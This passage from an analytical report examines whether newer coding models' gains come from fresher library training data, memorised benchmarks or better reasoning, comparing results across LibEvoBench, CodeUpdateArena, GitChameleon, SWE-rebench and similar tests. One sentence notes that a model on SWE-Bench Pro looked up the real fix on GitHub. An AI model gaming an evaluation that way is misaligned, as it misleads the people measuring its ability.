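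Other tests also suggest that greater ability alone does little to help models use unfamiliar functions. Liu and colleagues selected Python tasks that each model failed without help, which left 1,670 tasks for a 7-billion-parameter model and only 6% fewer (1,569) for a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. In the Rust tests by Liang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest on both stable functions (84.0%) and evolving ones (62.0%), but its 22-point gap between the two was wider than the average of 17.6.

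However, the Gemini comparison may understate the role of data. On PyTorch identification, Gemini 3 Flash scored 83.4 on stable functions, compared with its predecessor's 83.0, and 63.7 on evolving functions, up from 48.2. The gain on evolving functions is larger on any reasonable scale, and it looks very much like the result of better library coverage. Google may have added newer code in later training, or included more PyTorch code from before the cutoff.

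### PyTorch and NumPy give different answers

Results also differ widely between libraries, which the averages don't show. This table gives the change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 by library, using the version of API calling in which the model sees the code and a description of the function.

| Library and task | Extra gain on evolving functions (points) | Stable errors removed | Evolving errors removed |
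|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, calling | 7.8 | 46% | 56% |
| PyTorch, identification | 22.5 | 54% | 69% |
| PyTorch, signatures | 12.2 | 66% | 62% |
| NumPy, calling | −3.2 | 46% | 30% |
| NumPy, identification | 3.1 | 53% | 46% |
| NumPy, signatures | 0.6 | 44% | 37% |
| SciPy, calling | 3.9 | 45% | 46% |
| SciPy, identification | 8.6 | 53% | 60% |
| SciPy, signatures | 6.0 | 87% | 51% |

For PyTorch, scores rose by far more points on evolving functions than on stable ones, and on two of the three tasks the share of errors eliminated was also larger. For NumPy, that share was smaller for evolving functions on every task. The NumPy calling task is particularly useful because GPT-5.1 scored about the same on both kinds of function (74.4 on stable and 71.6 on evolving), so it hardly matters whether gains are measured in points or as a share of errors. Scores on that task rose slightly less for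 evolving functions, but the margins of error are about 3 points, so the true difference could be zero.

This pattern matches the documentation experiments by Li and colleagues, in which older data hurt predictions for PyTorch but not for NumPy. But any nine comparisons will include some striking ones, and nobody predicted this pattern before the test.

The types of mistake on PyTorch identification also fit the coverage explanation. GPT-5.1 answered 34.2% of the evolving items with a name that had never existed in any version studied, while GPT-5.4 did so on only 5.0%. That drop accounts for nearly all of GPT-5.4's 31-point gain. The rate of naming a real but wrong function fell only from 10.0% to 8.5%. A model has to invent a plausible name if it has never seen the real one. But the drop could also come from GPT-5.4 being better at remembering rare names.

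In Cipollone and colleagues' results for this task, GPT-5.1 gave invented names more than three times as often as real but wrong ones, and only 0.4% of its answers were names from another version. These figures suggest the opposite of their conclusion that models' errors come from confusing versions and not from making things up. Confusion between versions is much more visible in parameters. When GPT-5.1 had to recall the parameters of PyTorch functions whose signatures had changed, 12.2% of those it listed belonged to another version, compared with 6.4% for GPT-5.4.

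### A large benchmark gain with no gain in library knowledge

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 did almost equally well on LibEvoBench. The stable score went from 84.3 to 83.8 and the evolving score from 71.7 to 71.6. On PyTorch identification, GPT-5.1 did worse on evolving functions, scoring 54.8 compared with 60.0 for GPT-4.1. But GPT-5.1 did much better on the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of these tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, and GPT-5.1 solved 76.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025).

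GPT-5.1's stated cutoff is four months after the June 2024 cutoff given in OpenAI's *GPT-4.1*, so the coverage explanation predicts little improvement in library knowledge. It does not easily account for the 21.7-point gain on software repair, which did not come from better memory of these three libraries' interfaces.

OpenAI ran GPT-5.1 on the repair tasks with a high reasoning setting and tools for editing code, while Cipollone and colleagues ran it on LibEvoBench without reasoning. GPT-4.1 has no reasoning mode. Much of the gain may come from abilities that LibEvoBench switched off, or from exposure to the repair tasks. That doesn't weaken the point about coverage, because the facts a model learned in training are the same in both modes.

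The flat scores also show a problem with using the stable functions as a control. If scores on these functions measured general programming ability, they should have risen with GPT-5.1, but they didn't. They seem to measure mostly how well a model remembers libraries. GPT-5.4's 8.2-point gain on stable functions may therefore also come partly from better coverage of libraries in its training data, perhaps because that data contained more library code of every age. The difference-in-differences leaves out this gain. It estimates only the extra help that newer data gave with changed functions, which could be much less than the data's total effect.

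GPT-5.5 adds little evidence on this question. Its stated cutoff is December 2025, four months after GPT-5.4's, and it scored 0.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on stable functions and 0.3 points lower on evolving ones. Both models' cutoffs come after every library version in the test, so both should have seen at least some data on each release.

### Cutoff dates and accumulated code

Cipollone and colleagues checked whether models do equally well on every library version released before their knowledge cutoff and badly on every version released after it. They grouped releases into ten-month periods before and after each model's stated cutoff, leaving out the Qwen models because their developer doesn't publish one.

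Scores on stable functions stayed flat throughout. For models with a training cutoff partway through the library versions studied, scores on evolving functions fell by 4.8 points across the periods before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have cutoffs later than the newest version, but they still did worse on evolving functions than on stable ones, and the gap grew towards the newest versions.

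The researchers attribute the decline to how much code using each version existed at training time, since programmers write most of the code for a release after it comes out. This would also explain why Liu and colleagues found that a model could still struggle with some functions released before its cutoff. They kept those functions in their benchmark because they could not have identified this gap from release dates alone.

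The flat stable scores are a good control for anything that makes newer releases harder in general, since the stable and evolving items come from the same versions and use the same prompts. They can't rule out differences in the evolving functions themselves. As a library matures, its maintainers may add more specialised functions that few people use. One PyTorch item asks for the parameters of `torch.ao.nn.intrinsic.qat.LinearReLU`, and a model could easily know little about that function even ten years after its release. Cipollone and colleagues didn't count the examples in any model's training data, so the effect of accumulated code is a plausible inference.

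The 8.3-point fall after the cutoff shows that the date still matters. It may understate the fall for functions a model has never seen, because most evolving functions in a late release had already existed for some time.

### More reasoning, descriptions and version numbers

Perhaps models have learned the newer functions and only need more time to retrieve them. To test this, the researchers repeated the PyTorch part with reasoning switched on for three models. The table shows the gap in points between stable and evolving scores for the oldest and newest releases.

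| Model | Oldest, no reasoning | Newest, no reasoning | Oldest, with reasoning | Newest, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.5 | 24.8 | 5.2 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.5 | 20.2 | 5.5 | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 10.9 |

Reasoning raised scores and helped slightly more with evolving functions, but the gap still widened about as much from the oldest release to the newest as it did without reasoning. A model can't easily deduce an arbitrary function name it never learned.

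This experiment also checks the difference-in-differences, because it changes how well a model reasons without changing its training data. For GPT-5.1, reasoning narrowed the PyTorch gap by 2 to 3 points. Moving to GPT-5.4 without reasoning narrowed it by about 14 points, averaged over the three PyTorch tasks in the earlier table. Longer reasoning isn't equivalent to a better model, but a difference that large is hard to explain without some improvement in the model's knowledge of PyTorch.

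Adding a description of the missing function to the code raised API calling scores by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues call this description documentation, but they had removed the function's name and cut the text before any list of parameters, so what remained mostly described what the programmer wanted to do. In the `torch.compile` example, the code alone is a strong hint, but in many programs several functions could fit the gap. The gain therefore shows that models often knew the right function but couldn't tell that the code needed it. It is weaker evidence about whether a model can use an interface it has never seen. Experiments that supply the facts about the interface, such as *When LLMs Lag Behind*, test that better.

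Adding the library version to the description made little difference. On evolving PyTorch functions, it changed the three models' scores by 1.2, 1.6 and −0.1 points without reasoning, and by 2.5, 2.8 and 1.7 points with it. So models can make a little use of a version number when they reason, but they seem mostly not to have learned which functions belong to which version. We'd expect this if most of the code in their training data had no version label.

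The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool and a thinking budget for all 16,444 PyTorch calling items, but it never used the tool. They argue that a model searches only when it detects a gap in its knowledge, and that it doesn't detect one when its knowledge of a function is outdated or incomplete. That is a risk for anyone relying on search to keep code current. But the instructions told the model to output only the missing code, which may have discouraged searching. The model also never received an error during the test. In ordinary programming, an agent can run its code, and an error gives it a much better reason to open the documentation.

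### How far the results reach

The main obstacle to applying these scores to everyday programming is that the tests did not include agents. Agents can fix many wrong names themselves, so a 14.8-point gain on evolving functions could mean a much smaller gain in finished work. Cipollone and colleagues leave tests of complete agents to future work.

The calling items come from public repositories, so some models may have trained on the exact files they use. Models are more likely to have memorised older files, which have had more time to spread through the web, so the researchers' argument that memorised answers would produce equal scores across versions isn't convincing. Their better argument is that the same decline appears in identification and signature recall, which they built from lists of functions rather than from anyone's code. It also appears in a smaller test of those two tasks on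 Django, Transformers and the networking library aiohttp.

The hardest limitation to address is that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 differ. GPT-5.4 may be larger, or may have been trained on more code of every age or more PyTorch code in particular. Any of these could improve its recall of rarely used functions, and evolving functions are probably rarer than stable ones. A fairer comparison would match each evolving function with a stable one that appears about as often in public code and that the older model gets right about as often. Matching on the older model's accuracy would also make the choice of scale matter much less.

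## Does supplying the documentation close the gap between models?

If we give an old and a new model the same current documentation, we can compare them without knowing what either trained on. Suppose every task needs a recently changed function, and the old model solves 40% of tasks while the new one solves 60%. With the documentation in the prompt, the scores rise to 68% and 70%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 2, so most of it came from information the old model lacked. If the scores had risen to 50% and 70% instead, both models would have benefited, but the gap would be as wide as before.

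Models sometimes ignore documentation that contradicts their training data, and the documentation contradicts more of the old model's training data than the new model's. The second result therefore doesn't prove that the new model is better at using information.

Supplying the documentation can leave a gap between two models even if both respond to it equally well. Suppose the old model's training data has nine uses of an outdated function for every use of its replacement, so the model picks the replacement 10% of the time. The new model's data has equal numbers of each, so it picks the replacement 50% of the time. If the documentation multiplies the odds of picking the replacement by 30 for both models, the old model's odds go from 1:9 to 30:9, or 77%, and the new model's go from 1:1 to 30:1, or 97%. In this rough example, the remaining 20-point gap comes entirely from the difference in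 training data.

Researchers can reduce this problem by testing changes made after both models' training data ended, so that both were trained only on the old version. Testing entirely new functions is better still, because there is no old version that the models could use instead.

### Real updates from eight libraries

*When LLMs Lag Behind* tested how well models follow documentation about changes made after their training. The researchers collected 270 updates from eight Python libraries, all released after December 2023. These were 128 changes to existing functions, 97 new functions, and 45 deprecated or removed functions with a recommended replacement. Eleven models had to write a short example using each updated function. The prompt named the function, so the models didn't have to work out which one they needed.

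In the first condition, the prompt contained only a brief description of the update. The second added the documentation page, with the function's parameters and notes on how to use it. In the third, the model also had to reason through the material before writing code. In the fourth, the model then checked its code against the documentation and corrected it without running the code.

The study's headline figures cover only the examples that tried to use the update. The share of these that ran without an error in the right library version rose from 42.55% with the description to 66.36% with the documentation, a gain of 23.8 points, or 56% in relative terms. Reasoning and self-checking together added about 7.5 points more, a relative gain of 11%, and about four-fifths of that came from the self-check. As a share of all the examples, working code rose from 34% with the description to 58% with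 the documentation and 67% with the self-check.

The study can compare models of different sizes, but it can't compare old training data with new because all 11 models have training data from 2023 or earlier. The table gives the percentage of the 270 updates for which each model wrote working code, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Description only | With documentation | With reasoning and self-check |
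|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 27 | 62 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 42 | 69 | 74 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 24 | 62 | 70 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41 | 60 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 1.5B | 13 | 32 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 32B | 40 | 57 | 72 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 72 | 80 |

Documentation removed the gap between the small and large CodeLlama models and halved it for DeepSeek-Coder, but hardly changed it for the R1 models. The R1 models are the newest of the three open families, and their developer trained them to reason, but the largest one used the documentation less successfully than DeepSeek-Coder 33B until it was allowed to check its work.

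The researchers attribute many of the failures to conflict between the documentation and what the models had learned. In one example, GPT-4o mini received the documentation for NumPy's new `unique_values` function but called the old `numpy.unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name. Only about 56 of the 976 failures remaining in the fourth condition showed conflict this clearly, by using the outdated function alone or alongside the new one. Conflict could also explain the 82 examples that ignored the update and roughly 330 that used wrong parameters or misjudged how the function behaves. If it explained all of those, it would account for nearly half the failures.

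Some of those mistakes clearly have another cause. In one, GPT-4o mini wrote `genz-malek` instead of `genz-malik` when choosing an integration rule in SciPy. About 374 other failures were unrelated to the update.

Documentation can also lower a model's score. On changes to existing functions, CodeLlama 13B wrote 44 working examples from the description and only 17 with the full documentation. After the self-check it wrote 77. GPT-4o mini dropped from 94 to 87 with the documentation. A model's score "with documentation" therefore depends a lot on how the test presents the documentation.

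### Invented updates that no model has seen

Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024), in *CodeUpdateArena*, invented library updates so that models could not have seen them in training. They had GPT-4 write 161 changes to 54 real functions in seven Python packages, along with 670 programming tasks that the changes make easier. For example, `numpy.argsort`, which returns the order that would sort an array, gains an option to sort in reverse. The researchers filtered the updates by hand.

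Each solution ran twice, once with the invented function installed and once with the real one. It counted as using the update if it passed every test in the first run and failed at least one in the second. The table gives the percentage of first tries that used the update by this measure, and the percentage that worked whether or not they used it.

| Model | Uses the update, no documentation | Uses the update, with documentation | Any working solution, no documentation | Any working solution, with documentation |
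|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.4 | 6.7 | 28.4 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B v1.5 | 3.2 | 11.8 | 46.8 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 2.7 | 34.1 | 54.1 | 63.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 2.9 | 58.7 | 51.8 | 68.4 |

Hardly any solution used the library updates without documentation. When both models had it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4 by about 25 points. Neither model had trained on anything about these changes, so newer library data can't explain the lead.

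Better general problem solving doesn't explain most of the 25-point gap either. With documentation, GPT-4 found a working solution almost as often as Claude. But although the prompt asked the models to use the update, about 30 points of GPT-4's success rate came from solutions that didn't depend on it, compared with 10 points of Claude's. This difference accounts for about 20 of the 25 points. Claude, the newer model, was mainly better at following the documentation and instructions. Because the two models come from different companies, however, the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between generations.

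### Gemini models with and without instructions

In March 2026, Google published *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026), which compares model generations on 117 prompts. The prompts ask for Python or TypeScript code that uses Google's SDK, the library that connects a program to Gemini. Google had replaced an earlier SDK with a new one, and a model failed if its code used an old SDK. Each model tried the prompts alone and then with a skill, a short instruction file that lists the current models, gives sample code and links to the documentation.

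Gemini 3 Pro and 3 Flash each passed 6.8% of the prompts without the Gemini API Agent Skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 28.2% to 96.6% with the skill, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. In a talk transcribed in Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, McDonald reported that the Gemini 2.5 models passed none of the prompts without the skill, and that 2.5 Flash reached only about 50% with it. The later Gemini 3.5 Flash passed over 70% without the skill and about 90% with it.

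Documentation closed one gap in these results but not another. Gemini 3.5 Flash led 3.1 Pro by more than 40 points without the skill, but 3.1 Pro was slightly ahead with it. Almost all of the newer model's lead therefore came from information that the skill also supplies. McDonald attributes the lead to a more recent knowledge cutoff and extra training on the SDK.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro have the same stated cutoff, but the skill widened the gap between them from 28 points to 47. Schmid and McDonald attribute this to the stronger reasoning of the newer models. However, the skill originally linked to two full API specifications of more than 80,000 tokens each. When the team removed those links, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to 70%, while Gemini 3 Flash lost just under 2 points. Much of the older model's apparent difficulty with documentation therefore came from the amount it was given.

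The test checks only which SDK the code uses, not whether the code works. Google also chose the subject because its models were failing at it, so the 40-point effect is weak evidence about ordinary programming. The test is still the clearest case in which a large gain from one commercial model to another nearly disappears once both have the same information.

### Choosing the right version

A model may be trained on every version of a library and still write code for the wrong one. *GitChameleon 2.0* tests this with 328 Python problems based on documented changes in 26 libraries. Most of the library versions date from 2021 to 2023, so most of the models were probably trained on them. The prompt states the version, and hidden tests check the answer with that version installed.

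The strongest models in the original tests solved 48% to 51% of the problems. Gemini 3 Flash, added later, solved 55.2%. In most settings, success rates varied little with a version's release year, which suggests that a lack of training data about recent releases wasn't the main difficulty.

The researchers then tried two kinds of help. With retrieval, a program searched 536 pages of documentation and gave the model the three that seemed most relevant. With self-correction, if a model's first answer failed, it received the error from one short visible test and tried again. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the hidden tests.

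| Model | Alone | With retrieval | With self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 52.1 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2 | 48.8 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 33.8 | 37.8 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.1 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 56.1 | 65.9 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 did equally well without retrieval, but GPT-4.1 led by 6.4 points with it. If that lead is real, the newer model is better at using documentation but no better at remembering libraries. Each score has a standard error of 2.8 points, though, so the lead could be due to chance.

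Retrieval narrowed the gap between the two Gemini models from 12 points to 1.5, but widened the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano from 15 to 21. The Gemini result may be partly due to chance in the scores without retrieval. When the researchers added some randomness to the answers and averaged ten runs, Flash scored 46.4% without retrieval and Pro scored 41.0%.

Even with retrieval, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, solved only 59.4% of the problems. The search program found only about half of the relevant pages, so this result doesn't show how often models fail when they have the right documentation. Liang and colleagues saw a somewhat larger gain from retrieval in Rust, where the functions were too new for the models to know.

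An error message helped every model in the table more than documentation did. It also eliminated the larger models' advantage, and GPT-4.1 nano went from 15 points behind GPT-4.1 to 4 points ahead. Scores rose even more on the visible test than on the hidden tests, so some corrections satisfied only the visible test. Still, the nano model must have been able to write far more of the right code than it did in its first attempts.

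The results for agents are similar. The researchers gave three models a web search tool, with and without a sandbox for running code. The sandbox raised the score in eight of nine combinations, by 4 to 25 points. GPT-4o solved 24% to 34% of the problems with search alone, compared with 49.1% with no tools, perhaps because the agent software hindered it.

Web search may not settle a question about versions, as one failure shows. An assistant called Zencoder tried the Bessel function task described earlier, where the right call depends on the PyTorch version, in this case 1.10. After several web searches, it still couldn't confirm that `torch.special.i0` was available, so it wrote its own approximation. For an input of 20, the approximation is off by about 0.6%, while the test allows roughly 0.001%. PyTorch 1.10 does include the function, and running one line of Python on the installed package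 would have confirmed that.

### What documentation doesn't supply

When documentation closes a gap, missing information is the best explanation, as with Gemini 3.5 Flash. This conclusion may be too strong if both models score near the maximum, which would hide a difference in ability, or if the added text helps with more than the interface. The descriptions that Cipollone and colleagues supplied, for instance, mostly stated what the programmer wanted to do.

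A gap that remains even with the documentation is harder to interpret, partly because documentation is a poor substitute for training on real code. Liu and colleagues tested this in CodeUpdateArena by training small models on the invented updates. DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 used an update correctly in 3.2% of tries before this training and 3.6% after training on the update's documentation. The rate was 11.8% with the documentation in the prompt and 29.4% after training on a couple of programs that used the update.

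Practice at the format explains only part of that gain. In a smaller run of the same experiment, training on examples of other updates raised the score to 9.6%, compared with 34.8% when the examples included the update being tested. But the training also damaged the model's other skills, cutting its HumanEval score from 67.1% to 37.3%.

A new model trained on hundreds of programs that use a function may keep its lead over an old model given only the documentation, even if the two reason equally well. Supplying worked examples with the documentation would make the test fairer, but it would not remove the effects of having test problems in the training data. If the new model has memorised a benchmark's answer, the old model won't find that answer in the documentation, and the remaining gap will look like better problem solving by the new model.

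### Agents that read the installed package

An agent working on a real project usually has the library's own code, which is more reliable than documentation because the installed package is always the right version. The agent can list the package's functions, print a function's parameters or open the source file, and it doesn't need the date of any change the maintainers made.

In *Code-QA-Bench*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how much models can learn from code alone. They copied ten Python projects from SWE-bench and removed all comments, documentation files and docstrings (the explanations programmers write inside functions) from the copies. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered questions about the projects first from memory, then with the stripped code, and finally with the full project. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

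On 100 questions written to require documentation, the average score was 0.629 from memory, 0.860 with the code stripped of documentation, and 0.931 with both code and documentation. Reading the code added 0.231, and documentation added a further 0.071. On 528 questions that can be answered from the code alone, documentation made almost no difference. The stripped code still had descriptive function names and type labels, which give a good deal of information about what it does. No test supplied documentation without code, so the 0.071 gain shows only what documentation adds for a model that can already read the source.

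Supplying the code closed the gap between one pair of models. On the 528 questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.442 from memory and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.560. With the stripped code, they scored 0.892 and 0.891. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than DeepSeek from memory but only 0.772 with the code, so access to the code doesn't make all models equal. The questions were about well-known projects, not programming tasks, and Claude had helped write them.

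If programming works the same way, library coverage should matter much less for an agent than for a model writing from memory. Willison's success with tools he had only just written also suggests this. A gap in coverage would then mostly slow the agent down. Suppose a program needs 50 library calls, and an old model is unsure of ten while a new one is unsure of two. The old model makes eight more lookups, and both finish the job.

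That works only if the agent realises it needs to look. It may not realise this if an outdated call still runs, as with the least-squares function whose arguments changed order.

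## Do the gains hold on tasks, libraries and languages the models cannot have seen?

Unseen tasks and unseen libraries test different explanations for the gains. A model can't have memorised the answer to a task written after its training ended, but if the task needs only long-established NumPy functions, the model may still benefit from years of NumPy examples. Similarly, a model can't have learned a library released after its training ended, but if the library sorts lists, the model has already seen thousands of sorting programs.

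| What is new | What this removes | What can still help a model |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Memorised answers | Coverage of the libraries, practice at similar tasks |
| The library or language | Library coverage | Remembered solutions to the same task in other code, practice at similar tasks |

If exposure to the tests explains a gain, the gain should shrink on new tasks. Say an old model solves 50% of an old benchmark and a new one solves 70%. If they solve 45% and 48% of the tasks written after both models' training ended, most of the gain came from exposure. If they solve 45% and 65%, exposure explains none of it. Comparing the models on an invented library tests the coverage explanation in the same way. Neither comparison removes the effect of practice, since training on thousands of past contest problems can help a model solve new ones.

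### Contest problems with dates

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) collects problems from three programming contest sites and records the date of each contest. Researchers can then score a model on only the problems published after its knowledge cutoff, or after its release if the developer gives no cutoff. To compare two models fairly, they use problems newer than both cutoffs. The paper's version has 612 problems from May 2023 to August 2024, and the researchers ran 52 models on it.

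The early results suggested that some models had seen the older problems. A DeepSeek coding model did much worse on LeetCode problems from after August 2023, just before its release, and GPT-4o's score fell in late 2023, around its training cutoff. Claude 3 Sonnet's score fell after April 2024, which is harder to explain by memorization. The model still did well on the April problems, which it can't have trained on because Anthropic released it in March. Each two-month window had only about 40 LeetCode problems, so chance could move a score by about 8 points.

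Jain and colleagues also found that some models, mostly fine-tuned open ones, did well on HumanEval but poorly on the dated problems, so a good part of their apparent progress didn't carry over to new tasks. Most commercial models did well on both.

As with the earlier Codeforces tests, training data about newer libraries can't explain much of a gain on contest problems. Contest problems are a good test of whether a model has become better at short algorithmic tasks, but most programmers spend little time on those.

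### Fresh issues from GitHub

SWE-rebench (2026) applies the same idea to software repair. It collects recent issues from public GitHub projects and flags a score if the model was released after the tasks. Because an agent may fix a bug in one run and miss it in the next, SWE-rebench averages scores over repeated runs.

The February 2026 set has 57 tasks from 46 projects. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%. The table compares earlier and later models from the same developers on those tasks.

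| Earlier model | Tasks solved (%) | Later model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | GPT-5.4 | 62.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 58.7 | GLM-5 | 62.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 57.4 | Kimi K2.5 | 58.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 54.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | 51.9 |

The average gain is only 0.3 points, but this is weak evidence that recent progress disappears on new tasks. The models in each pair came out only months apart, progress on SWE-bench Verified had also slowed to about 6 points in six months, and a set of 57 tasks is too small to detect a gain of a few points. Scores may also have a ceiling. Each of the ten highest-ranked entries solved between 68% and 75% of the tasks at least once in five tries, so perhaps a quarter of the tasks are extremely hard or have tests that require something the description omits.

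Wider comparisons show more progress. On tasks from November 2025, SWE-rebench found a large improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. Both models have the same stated cutoff, ten months before the tasks appeared, so remembered fixes and newer library coverage are unlikely to explain the gain. On the December tasks, the open model GPT-OSS-120B nearly doubled its success rate when it reasoned at high effort. Its weights, and therefore its knowledge of libraries, were the same in both runs. Success on new issues thus depends a lot on how well a model works through a problem.

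Testing on fresh issues doesn't rule out the effect of library coverage, though. A project in February 2026 may depend on a library version from late 2025 that only the newer of two models has seen. A gain on such tasks is therefore good evidence that the improvement doesn't come from memorised answers, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't come from training on newer libraries. Testers also have to stop agents from looking up the real fix on GitHub, which one model did on SWE-Bench Pro.

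*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) avoids part of this problem with *Live-kBench*, a benchmark built from newly found crashes in the Linux kernel. The kernel uses almost no outside libraries, so newer training data about popular packages should hardly matter, although the kernel's own internal functions also change.

### Scores from different months

Kimi K2.5 solved 37.9% of the January tasks on SWE-rebench and 58.5% of the February ones, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 57.6% in December to 52.5% in February. Comparing one model's January score with another's February score could therefore show a 20-point gain between two equally good models.

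The mix of tasks changes every month, and in February the maintainers also changed the benchmark itself. They removed an 80-step limit and stopped giving models a worked demonstration. For some tasks, they began to supply the names and parameters of functions that the hidden tests call. This last change makes the benchmark fairer, as similar repairs did for SWE-Bench Pro.

Running both models on the same tasks under the same rules solves most of the problem, but the rules can still favour one model. Kimi K2 Thinking led Kimi K2.5 by 5.9 points in January and trailed it by 1.1 in February. Larger task sets would make such reversals less likely by chance. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026), a later update added 110 tasks from March to May 2026 and replaced the small monthly sets with larger batches.

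### Game-building tasks with and without published solutions

Another way to deal with drifting difficulty is to compare newer models' gains on two fixed sets of tasks with different kinds of exposure. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with 84 tasks in Roblox Studio, the program for building Roblox games. In one task, the agent has to find a school's lights and their switches among the game's objects and make every light start switched on. Thirteen models tried each task 16 times between May and July 2026. Claude Fable 5 had the highest success rate, 51.7%.

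Roblox published 46 of the tasks in October 2025, with their automatic checks but without solutions. It published the other 38 in April 2026, with solutions. For pairs of older and newer models from the same family, the researchers calculated how much more the newer model improved on the October tasks than on the April tasks.

| Family | Extra gain on the October tasks (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude | +0.7 |
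| GPT | +2.9 |
| GLM | −1.6 |
| Gemini | −5.8 |
| Average | −1.0 |

The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from −6.9 to +5.0, so there is no clear sign that newer models improved more on either set.

Both sets were exposed. The October tasks had been public for longer, while the April tasks came with their answers. If a newer model had trained on both sets, its scores on both could have risen by the same amount, and comparing them would have shown no difference. Turkel and colleagues also note that the test can't detect contamination that both generations share.

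The knowledge cutoffs make the result even harder to interpret. GPT-5.5's stated cutoff is December 2025, so its main training data shouldn't include the April solutions. Two of the three Gemini models in the test, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have a cutoff of January 2025, before either set existed. Yet Gemini has the largest difference of the four families. That suggests the differences come mostly from chance or from the kinds of work in each set.

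A null result on 84 tasks is also compatible with a sizeable effect. Even when two models are simply compared on all the tasks, the gap typically has to be 9.2 points for the benchmark to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The newer Claude, GPT and GLM models gained only about 6 points overall. The interval includes an extra gain of 5 points on the October tasks, which would add 2.7 points to the overall score, or nearly half of a 6-point gain. So the result is evidence against the idea that exposure to one set alone explains most of the progress, but it can't rule out a smaller effect, or a larger one that raised scores on both sets.

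### New tasks that follow old patterns

A problem written after a model's training cutoff may still closely resemble earlier ones. Contest authors reuse standard techniques, and a new bug in a web framework is often similar to an old one. In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) tried to break familiar patterns by changing a single operator, keyword or number in existing Python programs, for example turning `a + b` into `a - b`. They kept only changes that altered the program's output. They also randomly combined a small set of operations into list-processing programs that are very unlikely to appear in any training data.

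Ten models released between November 2023 and March 2025 had to predict each program's output. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for five of the models.

| Model | Released | Common list functions | Same functions, altered | Random programs | Altered LeetCode solutions from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | November 2023 | 91.7 | 37.3 | 45.8 | 25.5 |
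| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 100.0 | 80.1 | 91.3 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | November 2024 | 99.6 | 73.4 | 85.7 | 69.1 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| QwQ-32B | March 2025 | 100.0 | 95.7 | 98.1 | 95.5 |

All five models do well on the common list functions, but their results differ on the altered versions. DeepSeek-Coder gave the original function's output for 54% of the altered functions, so it may have matched the familiar function and ignored the change. GPT-4o did this 16% of the time and o3-mini never did.

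The LeetCode results show why a date filter isn't enough to rule out reliance on memory. GPT-4o predicted the output of 91.2% of the solutions from before the cutoff and 89.4% of those from after it. The small gap suggests it hardly relied on memory, but it scored 10 points lower on altered versions of the later solutions. Yang and colleagues think this is because people use the same common coding patterns before and after any cutoff.

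GPT-4o and o3-mini have the same stated cutoff, and the programs need little or no library knowledge, so newer training data can't explain o3-mini's lead. Memorised answers can't explain its score on the random programs. This is strong evidence that reasoning models became better at following unfamiliar code step by step. It is weaker evidence about programming as a whole, because working out what 20 lines of code do is a much narrower task than deciding what to write. Training on similar exercises may also have helped, since model developers can generate endless numbers of them and check the answers automatically. Scores are now so close to 100% that the test can't measure any progress since early 2025.

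### Rewriting benchmark programs

In *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) rewrote programs without changing their behaviour, then gave them to ten models. They renamed variables, replaced numbers with simple arithmetic (`5` might become `7 - 2`), swapped `for` loops with `while` loops, and added conditions that are always true.

On CRUXEval, where a model predicts what a short function returns, renaming the variables lowered the scores of seven of the ten models by less than 3 points. If those models had depended on the exact wording of the test, renaming should have lowered their scores more. Replacing the numbers lowered scores by between 9 and 25 points, but that rewrite also gives the model more arithmetic to do. In addition, only 455 of the 800 functions had a number to replace, and those may have been harder from the start, yet each model's drop is measured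 from the same original score used for every other rewrite.

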